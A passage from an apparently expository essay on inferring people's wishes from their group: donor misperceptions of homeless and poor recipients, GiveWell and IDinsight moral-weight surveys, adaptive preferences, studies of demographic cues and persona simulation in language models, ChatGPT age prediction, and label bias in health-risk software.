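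The homeless participants also said whether they would rather attend a programme that served free meals or one that offered counselling and support groups, and 48% chose the meals. Among the students, 76% thought that a typical homeless person would choose the meals. Schroeder and Epley take this gap as a sign of error, but the 76% is the share of students who expected a majority to choose the meals, not the students' estimate of how large that majority would be. If every student had believed that 55% of homeless people would choose the meals, every student should have answered "meals".

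When asked which programme the local organisation should fund, 56% of the homeless participants chose the meals. Most students (77%) had predicted that choice, and they were right about the majority. The ratings are better evidence that the students were mistaken, because both groups answered on the same scale.

Even people's own ratings need some caution, because people may exaggerate how much they care about meaning when a researcher asks. They also seem to underrate it in almost everyone else. Schroeder and Epley found that 85 recipients of a charity's help rated meaning at 7.92 for themselves and 7.21 for a typical fellow recipient. A difference in standing can't explain that gap of 0.7. But the students' guess was 2.4 points below the homeless people's own rating, so low standing probably accounts for much of the difference beyond that 0.7.

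### Knowing what someone wants and giving her something else

Schroeder and Epley also surveyed donors and recipients at the same charity's Christmas event. The donors again thought that food mattered most to the recipients and meaning least, whereas the recipients ranked meaning first. But the donors were much more accurate when they had to name an ideal gift. Among those who answered, 57% of the 28 donors and 68% of the 50 recipients named cash or an equivalent, and 14% of each group named food.

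The gifts were quite different. Of the 35 recipients who knew what they had been given, 80% had received food and none cash. The samples are small, and the donors' views about needs did not predict what they gave. Convenience or custom may explain the food parcels. Still, many donors apparently knew what recipients would like, so better information about those wishes might not have changed the gifts.

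Donors may also have ideas about what poor people ought to have. *Inequality in socially permissible consumption* (Hagerty and Barasz, 2020) reports 11 experiments on such judgments, with more than 4,000 American adults. In one, participants read about Joe, who won a $200 gift card and spent it on a television. They judged the purchase less acceptable when told that Joe's job was badly paid than when told that it was well paid or told nothing about his income (Warren, 2020, *Why are we so quick to scrutinise how low-income families spend*).

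MinnPost's *Why Americans are harsh in judging purchases made by low-income people* (2020) reports that participants found 19 of 20 kinds of goods and services less acceptable for a low-income buyer. The exception was personal care, such as shampoo and toothpaste.

Hagerty and Barasz attribute this to a belief that people with low incomes need less. In another experiment, participants rated how necessary 20 features of a home were for a family of four. They rated 17 of them, including a safe neighbourhood and being close to a doctor, as less necessary if the family had a low income. They even thought a poor family needed public transport nearby less than a rich family needed an attractive exterior.

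A family on a tight budget may have to give up features it still needs. A dangerous street, for example, is no safer for people who are poor. A participant who defended some of these ratings by saying that a tight budget makes fewer features strictly necessary would be confusing what the family can afford with what it needs.

Participants also chose whether to give someone a $100 gift card for a grocery shop or a $200 gift card for an electronics shop. More than half chose the electronics card for a high-income recipient, but only a quarter did for a low-income recipient. Hagerty and Barasz point out that participants therefore gave more money, on average, to richer people.

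This result is hard to interpret because someone who struggles to pay for food might prefer $100 of groceries to $200 of electronics, and nobody asked the recipients. The experiments about Joe show that observers judge what he is entitled to have partly by what they think he needs. They don't test what he wants, since he has already chosen the television. An agent that learned from the observers' judgments could easily mistake them for evidence of what he wants.

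### Asking poor households about lives and incomes

A 2019 survey in Kenya and Ghana asked 1,820 people living in poverty directly about their priorities. GiveWell, a nonprofit that advises donors on which charities do the most good per dollar, has to compare charities that prevent deaths with charities that raise incomes. Its *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries how they would make that trade-off. GiveWell therefore supported the research organisation IDinsight in carrying out the survey. Redfern, Li and colleagues report the results in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (2024).

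Economists usually measure the trade-off by asking what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 1,000 people would each pay $50 to reduce their own risk by 1 in 1,000, together they would pay $50,000 to prevent one expected death, and that amount is the group's *value of a statistical life*.

Where nobody has asked, researchers often take a figure from a rich country and scale it down by income:

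V_poor = V_rich × (I_poor / I_rich)^η

The value of a statistical life in one country can be estimated from the value in another by adjusting for income per person. The adjustment uses an exponent, η, which is an assumption about how steeply the value rises with income. Suppose the value is $10 million in a country with an income of $60,000 per person, and we want an estimate for a country with an income of $1,000. The estimate is about $167,000 if η is 1, but about $21,500 if η is 1.5. We are then inferring people's priorities from their low income, and the result depends heavily on an exponent that nobody has measured among people that poor.

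Another difficulty with asking poor people what they would pay is that a woman with hardly any money can't offer much to avoid death, however much she wants to live. Redfern and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by letting respondents spread the hypothetical payments over ten years. They also asked respondents to imagine dividing money for their community, where their own poverty would not limit their answers.

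In one such choice from IDinsight, Programme A saves six young children and gives $1,000 each to five very poor families. Programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 each to X families. The interviewers varied X. Suppose someone prefers A when X is 55 but B when X is 65. She would accept between 50 and 60 extra payments in place of one child's life, so she values that life at between $50,000 and $60,000. If she chooses A however large X becomes, her answers set no upper limit on that value.

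The willingness-to-pay questions gave a value of a statistical life of about $67,000 to $90,000, adjusted for local prices, and the choices between programmes gave similar figures. Redfern and colleagues conclude that this value may be higher in low-income countries than extrapolation from rich countries suggests. When respondents chose for their community, they showed a much stronger preference for saving younger lives.

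These answers differed from the assumptions GiveWell had been using for its donors. GiveWell (2020) expresses values as multiples of the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Before the survey, its median staff member had valued saving a child under five at 50 times that benefit. Afterwards, GiveWell raised the figure to 100.

In one respect, this was the opposite of the error that Schroeder and Epley's students made. The students overrated hunger, the most basic need, and underrated meaning, whereas GiveWell's staff gave less weight to survival, which is at least as basic as hunger, than the people in the survey did. So an agent can't correct its guesses about poor people simply by assuming that they care more about higher needs such as meaning than it had supposed.

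However, GiveWell did not fully trust the answers. The questions involved difficult arithmetic, and respondents may have said what they thought was proper. Many answers implied that a life was worth more than $10 million. Respondents also seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds much more than six- or nine-year-olds, which probably reflects small samples.

When GiveWell revised its values for different ages in 2020, it gave 60% of the weight to the views of about 70 of its largest donors, 10% to one staff member's earlier values, and 30% to a standard measure based on the years of life lost to a death. It gave the donors the most weight because it found their values the most plausible, particularly since their answers distinguished deaths just after birth from deaths at age one. It used the standard measure partly in place of the survey of people its charities serve, because it considered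 the survey's results by age too irregular to use. Those people's views on age therefore now counted only through a proxy.

GiveWell had good reasons to doubt particular answers. A person may sincerely believe that no sum of money can equal a life, but her answer won't help anyone divide a limited budget. But an organisation may check surprising answers more strictly than answers that match its assumptions, which would make the survey a weaker test of those assumptions.

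Even a reliable average would not show what a particular household wants. IDinsight's *Inside participants' responses why choose to save lives over cash transfers* reports that participants' answers and reasons both varied widely. "Poor household in rural Kenya" is a coarse category for this question, as for most others.

### When low standing shapes the wish itself

A deeper objection to asking people what they want is that those who have long had little may have learned to want little, so their answers reflect their low standing as much as their interests. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wishes *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. Someone deprived for years may adjust her hopes to what seems possible and report that she is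 content, and a policy that relied on her report would leave her deprived.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that governments should not rely on reported satisfaction to decide what people are owed. She proposed a list of capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and taking part in political life.

This objection is reasonable, but it weakens only some of the evidence. Homeless people rated meaning at 8.23, and the students guessed 5.79. If homelessness had lowered people's hopes, homeless people would presumably have rated meaning lower than they otherwise would have, so correcting for adaptation would widen the gap between the students' guess and the truth.

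Adaptation could matter more in the IDinsight survey, because respondents who had got used to living on very little might have underrated what extra income would do for them. That would make saving lives look more important by comparison. Nobody can tell from the answers alone whether this happened.

Even if low standing did distort people's answers about what they want, an observer's guess would not necessarily be better, because low standing distorts the observer's view as well. Hagerty and Barasz's participants thought that a family needed a safe street less if it was poor. They had fitted their idea of the family's needs to its circumstances. According to the theory of adaptive preferences, poor people make the same mistake themselves. Abraham Maslow, the psychologist known for the hierarchy of needs, did something similar in 1943. Schroeder and Epley quote his remark that a chronically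 unemployed person may remain satisfied for life if he gets enough food. If taken as a fact about poor people, that remark would justify giving them only food.

The theory of adaptive preferences describes a tendency, so it can't show which of one person's wishes have adapted to her circumstances. An agent that discounts her wish because people of her standing often adapt is again inferring from a category, and it needs evidence about her in particular before it overrides what she says. Better evidence would come from asking her again after she has learned about an option she had thought impossible, or had a chance to try it, and seeing whether her answer changes.

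Nussbaum's own proposal leaves people free in a similar way. She wanted governments to secure the capability and let each person decide whether to use it. For example, someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast.

The woman on the train may say she is happy to stand because she really is, or because she has spent her life trying not to be a nuisance. The agent can't tell which from her age. It can make the seat easier to accept by assigning it to her ticket before she boards, instead of asking her in front of the man who would otherwise get it. If she still prefers to stand, the agent should let her and give him the seat.

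## How language models guess a user's group and what it wants

In the examples so far, the agent already knew the person's category. A chatbot often has only the text a user types. To use group statistics, it first has to guess her group from that text and then rely on whatever picture of the group it formed in training.

A language model can misidentify a user's group or be wrong about what that group wants, and fixing one error doesn't fix the other. If an assistant mistakes a Jain guest for a Muslim and offers her halal lamb, more accurate information about what Muslims eat won't correct the mistake. Even if it correctly identifies her as a Jain, it may offer her fish if it has wrongly learned that most Jains eat it.

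### Cues to a user's group

Some users say that they are Black or female, while others reveal it less directly, through a first name, a dialect or the subjects they bring up. Researchers who study how a model treats a group usually pick one such cue and assume that the others would give the same result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts, using two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

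In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, or whether the way they had been treated was illegal. The right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers then added a cue. For explicit cues, they added a line of stored "memory" describing the user as, for example, a Black male. For names, the line gave a first name such as Tyrone. For dialect, another model rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the results. For conversation history, the researchers put a real person's earlier chats with a language model before the request.

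They also had each model classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models classified a user as Black when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. The ranges for names cover three lists.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Almost never |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | Never |
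| Earlier conversations | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Without any cue, LLaMA and OLMo classified nearly every user as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

These percentages don't measure how often a model is right when it classifies someone as Black, because that also depends on how many other users it misclassifies. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 users are Black, and that a model recognises 10% of them from their dialect but also labels 1% of the other 870 as Black. It will label about 22 users as Black, of whom only 13, or about 60%, are Black.

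Tonneau and colleagues also measured how much each cue changed a model's answer to each prompt, compared with its answer without a cue. The correlation between these changes averaged 0.66 when two different kinds of cue signaled the same race, and 0.98 when the same kind of cue signaled Black in one case and White in the other. So the answers depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signaled. Dialect was the least like the other kinds of cue, with an average correlation of 0.49.

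A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about bias by choosing a different cue. In eight of the nine comparisons between Black and White users (three models, three kinds of advice), at least one cue showed higher outcomes for Black users and another showed lower ones. In 32% of cases, an audit using only one cue would have found a difference in the opposite direction from most of the other cues.

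But many of these differences were small. OLMo's answers changed the most with dialect, and even there the gaps were between 4% and 8%. With so many prompts, a gap too small to matter to any user can still count as a reversal.

The model's guess about a user's race predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to signal. In a regression that controlled for both, along with the prompt and its reading level, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it guessed that a user was Black rather than White. The signaled race accounted for only $238. A user whom the model misclassifies may therefore get the advice it would give someone in a different group. But the regression shows only an association, and GPT-5.2's guesses about race had almost no association with its medical and legal advice.

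OLMo never classified anyone as Black based on dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. The reading level of the prompt also predicted the answers in all nine regressions. So a model can respond to how someone writes without assigning them to a group, and showing that it is bad at guessing users' groups doesn't rule out unequal treatment.

### When the text contains no cue

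*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) removed the cues. The researchers gave 18 models 212 ordinary questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and told the models to infer the asker's gender, race, economic status, location and education. Each characteristic had two possible values, such as urban or rural for location, but the researchers counted only a refusal to choose as correct.

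GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed the asker's characteristics almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. Some models were cautious only about certain characteristics. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, seldom guessed race or gender but guessed education for more than 95% of questions.

The models mostly guessed that users were male, White, well off, urban and well educated. Their reasons were often stereotypes. They tended to attribute technical questions to men, and questions about caring for others or planning a household to women. When asked what to know before going on a cruise, one model inferred that the user was female because she was planning ahead, and White because more White people take cruises.

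The models were told to guess, so these results show how readily they comply, not how often they profile users unprompted. Panda and colleagues looked for signs of unprompted profiling by comparing each model's ordinary answer with the answers it gave when told the asker was a man or a woman. In all three models they checked, the ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the ordinary answer's average distance was 0.93 from the men's version and 0.96 from the women's.

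That result has another possible explanation. If a model learns that a woman is asking about a career in software, it may add advice about being a woman in the field, but add nothing for a man. The answer it gives when it isn't told the user's gender would then resemble its answer to a man, even if it had made no assumption about who was asking.

Panda and colleagues argue that a model should abstain from labeling the asker when a question contains no evidence about them, because any label would be speculation. Even then, a model can use base rates without labeling anyone. If most of a service's users live in cities, "urban" is a reasonable guess for any one of them, but labeling them all "urban" can lead to worse decisions.

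Suppose that 60% of users belong to group X, and that 55% of them want short answers. The other 40% belong to group Y, and 90% of them want long answers. If a model assumes that every user belongs to X, it will give short answers and satisfy

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 37%

of users. A model that ignores the groups and goes by what users in general want will give long answers and satisfy the other 63%. Guessing the group has made things worse, even though the guess is right more often than not.

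Getting models to abstain from guessing can be fairly easy. When Panda and colleagues added an instruction to abstain, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared without any retraining. Most of the remaining guesses were that the asker was well educated.

### Unequal treatment without a guess

A model that declines to guess people's groups may still treat those groups differently. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) studied this with 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter users who had described themselves in a survey. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each recommended ten posts from each set of 100.

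In a separate test, the researchers had the models infer an author's characteristics from a post. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused for at least 76% of posts. Claude usually answered, but its answers were seldom much better than naming the most common category every time. It was right about race for 79% of posts, the same share it would have got right by always answering "White". It recognised 96% of White authors but only 17% of Black authors. It did better than the most common answer on gender (69% against 54%) and slightly better on political ideology (35% against 31%), but no better on the other six characteristics.

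The recommendations still differed by group when the models saw only the text of the posts. Authors aged 65 and over wrote a larger share of the recommended posts than of the rejected ones, by 3.5 percentage points. Authors aged 25 to 34 wrote a smaller share of the recommended posts, by 2.7 points, as did Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points depending on the model.

Much of the age difference probably arose because the models strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors but only 15% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. A model that favours such posts will promote older people even without information about anyone's age. When Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length and tone, the statistically significant gaps between groups typically shrank by about a third, but most remained significant.

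Once the models could see each post's likes and each author's followers, telling them the authors' characteristics made little difference, so hiding those characteristics would have done little to make the recommendations more even. The opening instruction mattered more. When the researchers asked for thought-provoking posts that would generate debate, men's share of the recommended posts was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rest, but there was almost no gap when they asked for popular posts.

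These were groups of authors, not readers. But the models had no information about the readers' tastes either, so they had to rely on some idea of what was worth reading. A reader who wanted posts by people in their twenties would have got fewer than a random selection would probably have given her.

The estimates for smaller groups are uncertain, since only 86 of the authors were Black. A model that fails to name an author's race also hasn't necessarily ignored it, because a model may respond to information that it can't or doesn't report.

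### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Suppose a model has correctly identified a user's group. To find out how it represents the group, researchers tell it to answer a survey question as a member, such as a woman or a person with impaired vision. They repeat this many times and compare its answers with those of real members.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities. For each identity, they collected answers from people who held it and from outsiders imitating them, then measured whether the model's answers were closer to the members' or to the imitations.

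For the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America, Wang and colleagues used six measures on four models, giving 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. The researchers also asked two questions on which identity might affect a person's opinion, one of them about immigration. On these two questions combined, the models resembled outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for women and members of Generation Z, but not for White people. Answering as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. It would be strange for a blind person to bring this up, though sighted people may imagine that it matters to a blind person's view of immigration.

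Wang and colleagues trace this *misportrayal* to the text models are trained on. Most writers don't state their race or gender, so training data rarely links a text to its writer's group. When a text does mention a group, the writer may well be an outsider. For instance, white people seldom mention their own race, so many explicit references to it may come from people of other races. The model's answers are therefore much like the students' guesses about homeless people, except that a user can't tell whose guesses they are.

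The second fault is *flattening*, where the simulated members are too much alike. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so it tends to repeat the most common view and omit the others. If 65% of a group prefer tea and a model says "tea" for each of 100 simulated members, it is right about the majority but leaves out the 35% who don't. Flattening does no harm when we need only the best guess for one member and both mistakes are equally bad. But if we should serve tea only when the chance that a member wants it is above 80%, we would wrongly serve it, because all 100 simulated members chose it.

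Wang and colleagues tried two partial remedies. To reduce flattening, they raised the model's temperature, which makes its word choice more random. To reduce misportrayal, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, since writers' names appear beside their own text more often than their race does. The names often brought the answers closer to those of real group members, but a gap remained. So although an explicit label makes a model much more likely to recognise the group, it may also make the model draw on what outsiders say about it.

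The experiments used models from 2023, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the size of these effects may well have changed. Wang and colleagues argue that the problems will persist in newer models trained the same way, but they don't claim this about models trained differently, such as on text that records who wrote it.

They also object that prompting a model with an identity assumes that the identity is what makes people's answers differ, a problem that more realistic answers would not fix. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* likewise lists "essentializing identities" as a fallacy. Someone who asks a model what women want from a train seat may get an answer based on gender when one based on height would have been more useful.

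### Simulating several people in each group

One response to flattening is to generate several different members of every group. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Demographic Pluralism* to estimate, without using any survey answers, how a country's people would answer a survey question. Their method has four stages.

1. A language model chooses which characteristics matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and it can add education, religion and ethnicity.
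2. The method forms every combination of these characteristics and estimates how common each one is from public statistics. If half of a country's adults are women and 20% are graduates, it takes 10% to be female graduates. (This assumes that gender and education are unrelated.) A model then removes combinations it considers implausible.
3. For each remaining group, a model writes a typical person and then several different perspectives that people in the group might have on the question.
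4. A model predicts the chance of each answer from each perspective. The method averages these chances within each group, then across the groups.

This resembles multilevel regression with poststratification, but the figures for each group come from a language model instead of a poll.

To score an estimate, Wu and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted shares P and the real shares Q:

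D = √(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

M is the average of P and Q, and each sum runs over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they have no answers in common. For a group that splits 65% to 35%, a flattened prediction of 100% to 0% has a distance of 0.45. A prediction of 50% to 50% has a distance of 0.13, even though it doesn't show what most of the group want.

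Wu and colleagues tested the method on more than 2,000 questions across 131 countries, with four models. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses one model for each of several broad communities. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the average distance on the full set was 0.268, compared with 0.355 for Modular Pluralism and 0.391 when the model was only told which country it was answering for.

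Vague predictions can score well, but this gain is unlikely to come merely from spreading the answers more evenly. Wu and colleagues looked separately at questions on which more than 60% of people agreed. On those questions, the method's predictions were about as concentrated as those of the other methods and still closer to the real answers.

The method also made estimates of particular groups' answers more accurate. For most of the simulated groups, the researchers could calculate the real answers from two large surveys. The average distance from a group's real answers fell from 0.381 with one generated perspective per group to 0.267 with several. That is still a large error, slightly more than the distance between a 65–35 split and a 90–10 split.

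Another sign that the model's pictures of the groups are inaccurate is that giving every group equal weight produced better national estimates than weighting the groups by their estimated size. If the pictures were accurate and the sizes were right, equal weights should have made the estimates worse. Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for groups with more weight, which helps explain why equal weights did better.

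### Accurate guesses that misreport a crowd

A system can predict individuals fairly well and still be wrong about what they want as a group, like the polling model in the example of the new road. This is a practical problem for online consultations, where thousands of people submit proposals and vote on one another's. Nobody can vote on every proposal, so some platforms predict the missing votes.

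The difficulty is easy to see in the example about tea. Predicting that each member of the group wants tea is right 65% of the time, but adding up those predictions gives a unanimous vote for tea. In general,

predicted approval − real approval = (false approvals − false rejections) / number of votes

Accuracy counts a mistake the same way whether it raises or lowers the total, so it doesn't show how far the total has moved. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 75% of the predicted votes are right, but a proposal's approval falls from 80% to 40%.

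They tested a range of prediction methods on 14 real consultations. Most methods used people's other votes, and some also used a language model to compare the text of the proposals. None needed anyone's demographic group. The researchers measured how well each method predicted votes hidden from it. For each proposal, they also found the group, such as an age band or political camp, whose approval the predictions misstated the most, and they averaged these worst errors across proposals.

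Methods that predicted individual votes more accurately were not reliably better at representing groups. For political groups, accuracy explained only 13% of the variation in the average error for the worst-represented group. The most accurate method came sixth on this measure. Even the best method misstated the worst-represented group's approval by an average of 21.7 percentage points.

That figure may make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. When only a few hidden votes come from a group, one wrong prediction can change the group's approval rate a lot, and choosing the worst group each time picks out such cases. This noise could also hide part of the link between accuracy and distortion. But a test of proposals' overall approval also showed signs of distortion. In every consultation, each method gave more than 5% of the proposals an approval rate outside the range that the observed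 votes made plausible.

Equal accuracy for every group would not solve the problem either. Lequeu and colleagues imagine that group A supports one proposal and opposes another, while group B does the reverse. A system that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups is equally wrong about each group, and it hides the disagreement the consultation was meant to reveal.

### How the errors combine

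Suppose a chatbot guesses a user's group correctly 70% of the time, and 65% of the group prefer option A. If the chatbot acts on the group's majority preference, how often will the user get what she wants?

It is tempting to multiply the two figures, which gives 0.7 × 0.65 = 45.5%. But this is only the chance that the chatbot has the right group *and* that the user shares its majority view. Some of the users it puts in the wrong group will want A as well. If r is the share of them who do, the chance of giving a user what she wants is

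0.455 + 0.3r

The chatbot's accuracy depends on what we assume about the wrongly assigned users. It is right 45.5% of the time if none of them want A, 60.5% if half do, and 65% if they want A as often as members of the group do.

We are also assuming that the members the chatbot recognises are typical of their group. If it recognises people by their dialect, it mostly finds members who write in dialect, and their preferences may differ from those of the group's other members.

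Suppose two equally large groups have opposite tastes, with 65% of one preferring A and 65% of the other preferring B, and the chatbot recognises both equally well. Then r is 0.35, and the chatbot is right 56% of the time. It would be right 50% of the time if it ignored groups and 65% if it always knew the group, so mistakes about the group reduce the gain from 15 percentage points to 6.

Let g be the chance of guessing the group correctly and m the size of the majority in each group. The gain over 50% is then

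(2g − 1) × (m − ½)

When g is 0.7, the first factor is 0.4, so only 40% of the possible gain remains. When g is 0.5, there is no gain, no matter how much the groups differ.

Accuracy falls further if the chatbot is wrong about what the groups want. If it swaps their tastes, it will be right only 44% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that it has swapped them and an 80% chance that it has them right, it will be right 53.6% of the time on average. A developer who saw only the 53.6% couldn't tell whether to improve the chatbot's recognition of groups or its understanding of them, so it helps to measure the two separately.

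### The case for guessing anyway

Even a small gain is useful when an assistant knows nothing else about a user. It has to give her some answer, and treating everyone alike also involves a guess about what people want, which usually suits the largest group best. LLaMA and OLMo, for example, classified nearly every unmarked user as White. A supposedly neutral starting point can thus amount to assuming that everyone belongs to the majority.

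The defence is strongest when the user has said which group she belongs to, because the first kind of error is then rare. It is also stronger if surveys have shown what the group wants, and if she can easily change the result. Offering a vegetarian menu first to someone who has said she is a Jain meets all three conditions. The topic also matters, since demographics helped Malone and colleagues' models predict views on religion and politics but not tastes in entertainment.

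It is much weaker for a group the model has inferred from a name or topic. In the example above, the guess reduces the chance of a mistake from 50% to 44%. If a mistake causes a loss of 10, the expected loss falls only from 5 to 4.4, so the chatbot should still ask whenever asking causes a loss of less than 4.4. A visibly wrong guess may also offend the user, which could easily cancel out this small advantage.

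A similar defence applies to simulated groups. Wang and colleagues accept that simulations may be useful for a pilot study, or where questions would distress real participants. Wu and colleagues want estimates for populations and new questions that no survey has covered. Neither team regards simulations as a general replacement for asking people, and Wu and colleagues did not design their method to predict what any particular person believes.

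### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already uses an estimated category to set defaults for its users. In January 2026, it began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The signals it uses include how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active, how they use the account over time, and their stated age (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*).

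If the system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, including on sexual and violent material, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT will now guess your age to protect teens from sensitive content*. The estimate can change, so an adult may be switched from the ordinary version to the teenagers' version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that she then receives an email and can remove the restrictions by verifying her age.

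In an earlier post, *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI said it would use the under-18 version when it was unsure of someone's age. This follows the threshold rule for unequal harms. If giving a child the adult version is nine times as bad as giving an adult the under-18 version, the system should use the adult version only when the user is more than 90% likely to be an adult.

Such a rule can misplace many people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to children, and the system correctly restricts 90 of them but also restricts 5% of the 900 adults. 45 adults then end up in the teenagers' version, a third of everyone there. Adults whose habits look like a teenager's therefore bear much of the burden of the system's uncertainty, because they have to verify their age to get out.

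OpenAI uses age here mainly to decide which version a user is allowed to have, not to predict which one she would like. A 16-year-old can't get the adult version by saying she would like it. An adult can get it by proving her age, but stating her age may not be enough, since OpenAI treats that as one signal among several. Not relying on the user's word makes sense for a rule meant to protect children, who have a reason to lie about their age. It would make much less sense for a system that guessed a user's religion to choose her dinner, because she could correct that guess by saying what she wanted to eat.

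## Training AI systems on labels that stand in for what people want

If ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a teenager, she can correct the error by proving her age, but users can't correct an error in the labels a developer used to train a system. Testing won't reveal that error if, as with the caterer's software, the developer tests against more labels of the same kind.

### Health spending as a label for health need

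Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. Such software scores roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

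The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to give her a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the software to predict what each patient's care would cost.

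Cost is a plausible label because sick people generally need more care, but it also depends on how much care they manage to get. Suppose that treating each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year for patients who can easily see a doctor, and $1,500 for patients who can't and so miss some treatment. A patient with three conditions in the first group and a patient with four in the second will each cost $6,000 a year. Software that predicts spending perfectly will give them the same score, although the second patient is sicker.

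Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. In symbols, if R is the score and H is a measure of illness, an unbiased score satisfies

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. A White patient could therefore get a place in the programme while a sicker Black patient just missed one.

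Across the whole sample, the gap between Black and White patients depends on whether the label is illness or cost. Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, as we would expect if they found it harder to get routine care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software's cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups, so anyone who checked it only against that label would have missed these differences.

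Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the disparity by changing the label to something closer to health need. They estimate that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new label would achieve the full increase only if it measured need equally well for both groups. The number of chronic conditions is probably a better label than cost, but a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record, so people who rarely see a doctor still look healthier than they are. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, but neither label measures how much a patient would benefit.

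Later researchers have used the case to work out how a developer could catch such a label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing candidate labels, in this case total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. It reports that the method identified the least biased label from 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer and the hospital should have asked before deployment what the label measures, and for whom. It adds that enrolment might be unequal even if places were allocated fairly, because people also need trust, a common language and some skill in dealing with hospitals to take up an offer.

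### When more information makes a prediction worse

Giving a system more information about each person to compensate for a suspect label can make the system worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

Suppose a patient's annual spending is $1,000 times her illness score, plus $2,000 if she lives near a hospital. Two patients each spent $6,000 last year. The one near the hospital must have scored 4, and the one far away must have scored 6. Suppose also that the average score is 2 and that half of any excess over the average lasts into the next year. The nearby patient will then score 3 and spend $5,000, and the distant patient will score 4 and spend $4,000.

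Software that uses only last year's spending will give the two patients the same score. If the developer adds each patient's distance from the hospital, the software will predict spending more accurately, but it will rank the nearby patient higher even though that patient is healthier.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let Y be what we care about, Y′ the label, and Z a piece of information we might add. Suppose the resulting prediction is linear in Z. If, among people who are otherwise alike, Z is positively correlated with Y′ but negatively with Y (or the reverse), then leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random errors, adding information generally helps, as the usual advice suggests.

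Applying this rule requires data on Y to calculate its correlation with Z. Obermeyer and colleagues had health records as well as bills, but a developer who has only bills must rely on an argument about how distance affects illness and spending.

### Pooled ratings

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Each choice is direct evidence of what one person wanted, which seems much better than evidence from spending. But the label usually records only which answer won, not who made the choice or how much it mattered to her.

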